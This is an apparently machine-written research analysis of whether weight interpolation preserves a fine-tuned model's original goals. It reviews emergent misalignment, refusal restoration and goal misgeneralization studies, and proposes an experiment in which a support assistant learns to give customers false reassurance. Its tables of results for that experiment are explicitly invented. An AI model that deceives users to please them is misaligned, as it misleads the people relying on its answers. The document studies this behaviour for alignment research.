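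This weakens the case for mixed-in data in particular, because Kaczér and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the standard questions, and their ranking of the five defences might change with longer prompts. Mixed-in data can still help, however. The same study found a region of the model's internal activity that predicted which helpful examples would prevent misalignment, and rewriting examples to fall inside that region substantially reduced misalignment at both sizes.

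The length of answers in the training data also matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

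Their result undermines claims that a little good data quickly and durably repairs a misaligned model. It also raises the possibility that mixing in helpful examples might change a model's style as well as its values if those examples differ in length from the harmful ones. The evidence comes from one model. Rao and colleagues reproduced the original effect, so the evidence doesn't show that emergent misalignment is unreal.

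Format has a similar influence. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of the training prompts but kept their content, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. Schreiber and Goldstein's contrast between insecure code and medical advice might therefore partly reflect the difference between coding requests and requests for advice. This problem is more likely to affect comparisons between subjects than comparisons between checkpoints of the same run, which share their training data.

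### Head-to-head tests on refusals

Two studies compared weight averaging directly with other methods, but they measured refusals of harmful requests, not emergent misalignment. Farn and colleagues tested interpolation against dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps the trained weights small and, with an adapter, pulls the model toward the original. Dropout and weight decay reduced harmful answers only slightly over a range of settings, while interpolation reduced them more at similar or better task scores. However, weight decay may have shrunk the adapters very little, in which case this was not a fair test of making a smaller change to the model.

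Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, made a broader comparison. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions with answers. The task score runs from 1 to 10, and the other figure is the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse:

| Method | Dolly: task score | Dolly: harmful answers | Alpaca: task score | Alpaca: harmful answers |
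|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.46 | 15.96 | 4.98 | 18.46 |
| Better training settings | 4.89 | 4.62 | 4.67 | 8.08 |
| L2 penalty | 3.81 | 14.42 | 4.13 | 18.46 |
| Mixed-in safety examples | 4.30 | 4.81 | 4.97 | 9.81 |
| Running weight average | 4.33 | 2.70 | 5.38 | 3.08 |

The better settings, such as a lower learning rate and larger batches, restored most of the lost refusals on Dolly without averaging, and they also raised the task score. Farn and colleagues' interpolated models often improved on both measures too, so averaging isn't the only way to improve both.

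The running average gave the fewest harmful answers in the table. On Dolly, it gave about ten fewer harmful answers than better settings did, out of 520 requests, but its task score was lower. On Alpaca, it did better on both measures. On Qwen2.5-3B, prompts designed to get around refusals produced harmful answers slightly less often with better settings (66.7%) than with the running average (70.6%).

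It is also unclear how much this method averages the weights with those of the original model. In the paper's formula, each step keeps a share η of the running average and adds a share 1 − η of the current weights. At the best reported setting, η = 0.25, the original model's share would fall to about one in a million after ten steps, so the result should be almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. It wasn't, so the actual procedure probably pulled the weights back toward the original more strongly than the formula implies, which would make it partly a form of constrained training.

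Kim and colleagues also tried plain interpolation. An equal mix of the original and fine-tuned weights appears to have lowered harmful answers to less than 3%, while the task score stayed fairly steady. This is close to what the running average and the better settings achieved on Dolly. Across their fine-tuned models, harmful answers became more common as the weights moved farther from the original. Adding random noise to the original weights also destroyed refusals before it lowered the task score much. These results all favour the smaller-change explanation.

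The L2 penalty is the exception. It lowered the task score and restored few or no refusals, even though this kind of penalty normally keeps weights close to their starting values. How far the weights move can't be the whole explanation if the direction also matters, as the BLOCK-EM results suggest.

### Comparing results across studies

No published study appears to have compared interpolation with early stopping, a KL penalty, mixed-in data or BLOCK-EM on emergent misalignment at equal task performance. The refusal results can't replace that comparison. Rao and colleagues' misaligned models showed little sign of a problem on StrongREJECT, which tests how models respond to harmful requests, so a method could restore refusals without affecting emergent misalignment.

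Combining separate studies doesn't solve the problem either. On medical advice, Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty kept 69% of the narrow misalignment and only 8% of the broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà blended a Qwen adapter with a harmless one, and the blend that kept 70% of the narrow misalignment also kept 55% of the broad misalignment. The KL penalty looks far better, but the studies used models of different sizes and different tests of narrow misalignment, and blending in a harmless adapter is not the same as plain interpolation.

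Several methods without averaging prevented most of the harm while keeping most of the task skill, so averaging isn't necessary for that result. But each study compared its methods with ordinary fine-tuning under its own conditions, so the studies can't show whether interpolation would keep more of the original disposition at the same skill. Until someone tests that, the return of refusals after interpolation is as much evidence for a smaller change as for lower variance or a wider mix of features.

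## What experiment would tell an intended goal from its proxy?

To test whether averaging preserves a goal, a researcher has to train a model on data that fit two goals equally well and then put it in situations where the goals conflict. A well-known video-game experiment used this design, but without averaging. The experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment used other designs.

### The coin at the end of the level

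In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward. In training it was always at the far right, so an agent that ran to the end got as much reward as one that looked for the coin. The agents were trained on 100,000 different levels, so their skills carried over to new ones.

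When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this result as its example of goal misgeneralization.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

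An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the first figure alone would overstate how well the standard agent had learned the intended goal. It achieved (59.13 − 55.50)/(100 − 55.50), or about 8%, of the possible improvement over the baseline. Even that improvement may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

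Langosco and colleagues also tested which proxy the agents had learned, since "move right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training levels equally well. When agents could pass through the end wall, they kept moving right all 114 times they reached it. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of the same network had learned different proxies, so there may be no single goal for averaging to preserve.

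### A question that needed no answer

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They instructed it to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3, giving the value once it knew all the variables. They also gave it ten example dialogues, in which every expression had exactly two unknown values and the computer asked for both before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering 8. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, rather than the goal in its instructions.

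Gopher picked up this behaviour from its prompt, so there are no fine-tuned weights to average. A researcher could run a pilot study based on this example by fine-tuning a model on dialogues with two unknowns, then interpolating its weights back toward the original model's. Expressions without unknowns would be the conflict cases, and the researcher could score them without judging honesty.

### Has anyone averaged weights in such a test?

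No published study appears to have averaged models' weights and then tested the averaged model where an intended goal and its proxy conflict, though several come close.

Lawson and Qureshi (2023), in *Merging Decision Transformers*, averaged networks that controlled different simulated robots, choosing each robot's next movement much as a language model chooses its next word. Averaging only the attention layers, which combine information from different moments, kept 98% of one robot's performance and 79% of another's. Averaging all the layers brought performance close to zero. But some of the networks performed just as well with random attention weights, so averaging can look harmless because the averaged layers contributed little to begin with. The experiments also had no proxy, since each robot had one task and one measure of success.

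*LEMUR* (2026) averaged two controllers that had the same simulated body but different goals. One teacher weighted two objectives 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60. An 80/20 average of the controllers' parameters scored about 2,300 with the first teacher and 1,500 with the second, but the midpoint scored only 820 and 498. The midpoint controller was bad at both goals rather than a compromise between them.

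The two controllers shared their starting weights but were not fine-tuned from a capable model. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) did start from pre-trained networks, and interpolation worked. They mixed the weights of a simulated walker rewarded only for speed with those of one also penalised for forceful movements. The mixtures gave a smooth trade-off that was better than a straight line between the two walkers' results. They name goal misgeneralization as a risk but did not test for it.

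The closest study of language models is *Correctness vs Efficiency* by Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026). They trained models to write programs, using rewards that differed in strictness. A loose reward used only tests with small inputs, which a slow program can pass, while the strictest used every test. Interpolating from a loosely trained model to a strictly trained one barely changed the share of hard problems solved, but the failures shifted smoothly from programs that ran out of time or memory to programs that gave wrong answers.

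"Pass the small tests" is a real proxy for "write a program that works", so this experiment has much of the right structure. But both models had been through reinforcement learning on the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether interpolating with the original model can bring back a goal that model had before fine-tuning.

### Preparing the assistants

A test for the support assistant should first check that the original assistant pursues the intended goal. The researcher writes several hundred conflict cases, in which the truth would disappoint the customer and a falsehood would please them. The cases should cover many topics, such as failed disks, expired warranties and repairs that will take weeks.

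Each case needs two versions with the same plea for reassurance from the customer. In one, a diagnostic report shows that the disk has failed, and in the other it shows that the disk is sound. An assistant that pursues the intended goal answers the two customers differently. One whose goal is to please reassures both, and one with a habit of warning everybody warns both. A third version leaves out the report, which serves the same purpose as making the coin invisible. If the assistant announces a failure as often without the report as with it, its warnings don't depend on the facts.

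A few cases should separate one proxy from another, as the open end wall does. Suppose a customer hopes his working disk is dead because he would get a new computer. An assistant that tries to please him says it is dead, while one that has learned to sound reassuring says it is fine.

The researcher then fine-tunes the assistant on conversations in which every solved problem left a pleased customer, and repeats this about ten times with different random seeds. She has to search the data for accidental conflict cases, because a few may be enough to teach the intended goal. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to make a big difference, and 2% of a set of 5,000 conversations would be 100.

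The fine-tuned assistants might remain honest. CoinRun agents had no earlier goal, but the original assistant already has one that fits the support data, so training is less likely to change it. If the assistants do remain honest, averaging will have nothing to restore. To make the proxy easier to learn, the researcher could keep only conversations in which the assistant gave reassurance that turned out to be true; these conversations would still fit both goals.

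### Sweeping α and scoring the replies

Next, the researcher builds mixtures from α = 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with smaller steps where behaviour changes quickly. Each mixture answers every case 20 times. She records each reply and the probabilities of the truthful and the reassuring reply, because these probabilities can change while the most likely reply stays the same.

She could also try values slightly below 0, which move the original further away from the fine-tuned assistant. Zheng and colleagues similarly moved past their strictly trained model, away from the loosely trained one. On 141 problems that both models solved, the resulting model's programs ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict model's. If the support assistant became more likely to tell the truth at values below 0, that would suggest that the weight change from fine-tuning carries the tendency to please.

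Replies to the conflict cases are classed as intended, proxy or incoherent. The researcher measures competence separately, by having a technician with nothing at stake ask about the same report. A false reassurance should count as proxy behaviour only if the same mixture answers the technician correctly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes the same distinction between acting capably in a new situation and using that capability for the intended goal.

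These groups can overlap even in programming. A program that runs out of time may also contain a mistake that would have made its answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues re-examined programs that had run out of time and reclassified between 5% and 32% of them as incorrect, but the overall trade-off remained.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal way to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare how well two explanations predict an agent's path: that it is heading for some goal, or that it follows fixed responses to what is in front of it. In a grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent. When an agent wandered randomly until it met a memorised route, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex settings, so a test of support replies would need human or model judges. The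 replies compared should be of similar length, since Rao and colleagues found that differences in length can create misleading results.

### Four controls

Comparing interpolated models with early checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run helps test whether interpolation does more than limit training. The researcher matches each interpolated model to the checkpoint with the same score on ordinary support tasks, then compares the honesty of the two. A difference would not be conclusive, because a checkpoint's honesty also depends on whether the assistant first learned product knowledge or first learned to please customers.

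To show what weight averaging adds beyond output averaging, the experiment can also average the two assistants' next-word probabilities, using the same α. The evidence on which method is better is mixed. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for mixing weights, but its argument holds only if the loss curves in a particular way between the models. In the image-captioning experiments in *Rewarded soups*, output averaging did better but took twice as much compute to run.

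The third control averages the ten fine-tuned assistants without the original. This tests whether the proxy is an error common to all ten or one that arose by chance in only some runs.

Finally, the researcher needs a control in which the original model lacks the intended goal. She trains a copy of the assistant to please customers, gives it the same support fine-tune and interpolates between its weights before and after that fine-tune. No mixture should become honest. If some do, the original's goal may not explain the other results either. Mixing might, for example, have damaged the model's ability to write a convincing reassurance.

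### What each account predicts

The predictions for the variance and feature-diversity accounts come from the calculations in earlier sections. The third row covers the simpler explanation that interpolation works only because it undoes some of the fine-tuning.

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and locality | Weight and output averaging give similar replies. Mixtures are rarely more honest than a reliable original. Averaging the fine-tuned assistants weakens the proxy only if some of them did not learn it. | Assistants that all please customers, and rely on the same cues, become honest when averaged. |
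| Feature diversity | Mixtures can beat both parents on open questions where the parents make different mistakes. The advantage shrinks when only two replies are possible. | Mixtures gain nothing on such open questions, or gain just as much when only two replies are possible. |
| Smaller change | At equal task skill, an early checkpoint or a penalised run keeps about as much honesty as a mixture. | Mixtures keep clearly more honesty than both, at several levels of task skill. |

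Partial retention alone would not distinguish the three accounts, because under any of them an assistant could become more honest as α falls. The open questions and the matched checkpoints are more informative. For the open questions, the researcher should choose cases where the original assistant is too evasive and the fine-tuned one too reassuring, then present the same cases with only two possible replies.

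### Choosing α

A developer would normally choose α by testing several mixtures on held-out data and keeping the best. But in held-out support conversations, a solved problem and a pleased customer still go together, so a mixture that aims to solve problems can get the same score as one that aims to please customers. The score changes with α only because product knowledge and fluency do.

The figures below are invented. The task score is the percentage of held-out support problems solved. The next three columns describe replies to conflict cases, and the last column gives the percentage of reports that the mixture reads correctly for a technician.

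| α | Task score | Intended | Proxy | Incoherent | Correct for technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 96 | 2 | 2 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 78 | 94 | 3 | 3 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 85 | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.6 | 88 | 48 | 46 | 6 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 17 | 79 | 4 | 90 |
| 1 | 88 | 10 | 86 | 4 | 89 |

Choosing by task score gives α = 0.8. That mixture does better than both parents on support problems and at reading reports, but it tells the truth in only 17% of conflict cases. At α = 0.4, the company would keep 14 of the 18 points that fine-tuning added to the task score, and the assistant would tell the truth in 85% of conflict cases. If the company required at least 90%, it would have to choose α = 0.2 and keep only 8 of the 18 points. It could not identify either of these lower settings from the task score alone.

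The method in *Rewarded soups* avoids this problem by choosing the mixture that scores best on the user's own reward. The computer maker would need to score whether each problem was really solved, on cases where customers' ratings were misleading. Zheng and colleagues' results show why a developer needs such a score. The share of hard problems solved hardly changed between their two models, so a developer could not have used it to identify which mixture wrote efficient programs.

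The company therefore needs conflict cases to choose α, but it could also add them to the training data, and the CoinRun results suggest that even a few might help a lot. Averaging is worth the trouble only if it also helps with conflicts that nobody anticipated. To test this, the researcher should choose α using cases from some topics, such as disks and warranties, and then test the mixture on others, such as refunds and delivery dates. She should also fine-tune a second assistant on data that includes the first set of cases, and compare it with the mixture on the new topics.

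The final test needs many cases, because a mixture that gives no false reassurance in 100 independent cases could still give it in about 3% of cases overall. On a busy support line, that would mean misleading many customers.

### Can a goal be blended?

A mixture that tells the truth in half the conflict cases might give every customer an even chance of an honest reply. Or it might follow different goals in different contexts, for example by always being honest about warranties and never about disks. Repeating each case 20 times would distinguish these possibilities. With even chances, nearly every case would get between 5 and 15 honest replies, while an assistant that switched by topic would give either 0 or 20.

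A smooth average can hide sudden switches in individual cases. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat over a range of α that included values outside 0 to 1. But the models solved 24.4% of the problems at every α, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some values. If each conflict case likewise switched from truth to reassurance at its own value of α, the average would decline smoothly even though no single reply blended the two goals.

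Dubiński and colleagues diluted the insecure code in the training data and tested the models with prompts that resembled code. Misaligned answers to some questions appeared suddenly above a certain share of insecure code, while on other questions they peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The peaks remained with six training runs at each of three shares. Weight averaging may behave differently, but a sweep that recorded only averages across questions would miss such a pattern.

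Abilities can change more evenly. Zhou and Rodolà gradually restored the part of a jointly trained adapter that merging could not reproduce. The model's success rate at finding a secret word rose from 9.7% to 23.7%, staying within 1.4 points of a straight line. The experiment involved no conflict between goals, so it shows only that a behaviour fine-tuning did not directly train can return without a threshold.

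Some agents behave as if their goal lay between two others. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid world where monsters attacked it and shields protected it. Monsters were almost always present in the short training episodes, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In longer test episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, though less than if it had always preferred shields to apples. *Will it Blend?* (2018) deliberately produced a blend by combining two sets of estimates of how much reward each action would bring. Changing the weight given to each set changed how many beige squares and purple circles the agent collected. This is a form of output averaging, and the agent could pursue both goals in turn, whereas the owner of the failed disk gets one answer, which is either true or false.

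A blended goal in the stricter sense used by Ngo and colleagues, where a model plans toward an outcome, would produce a recognisable pattern. Suppose an assistant gives weight w to pleasing the customer and 1 − w to solving his problem. Let the truth be worth 1 toward solving the problem and a falsehood 0, and let d be how much more the falsehood pleases him. The assistant then tells the truth only if

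1 − w > wd

If the mixture has a single goal that compromises between those of its two parents, it lies only when d is above 4 at w = 0.2, above 1 at w = 0.5, and above 0.25 at w = 0.8. It would be honest about small disappointments and lie about large ones, and the threshold for lying would fall as w rose. A researcher could test this by varying how much the customer has to lose, from a few replaceable files to the only photographs of his children. If honesty depended on the topic or the wording instead, the mixture would more likely have a collection of separate habits from its parents than a single compromise goal.
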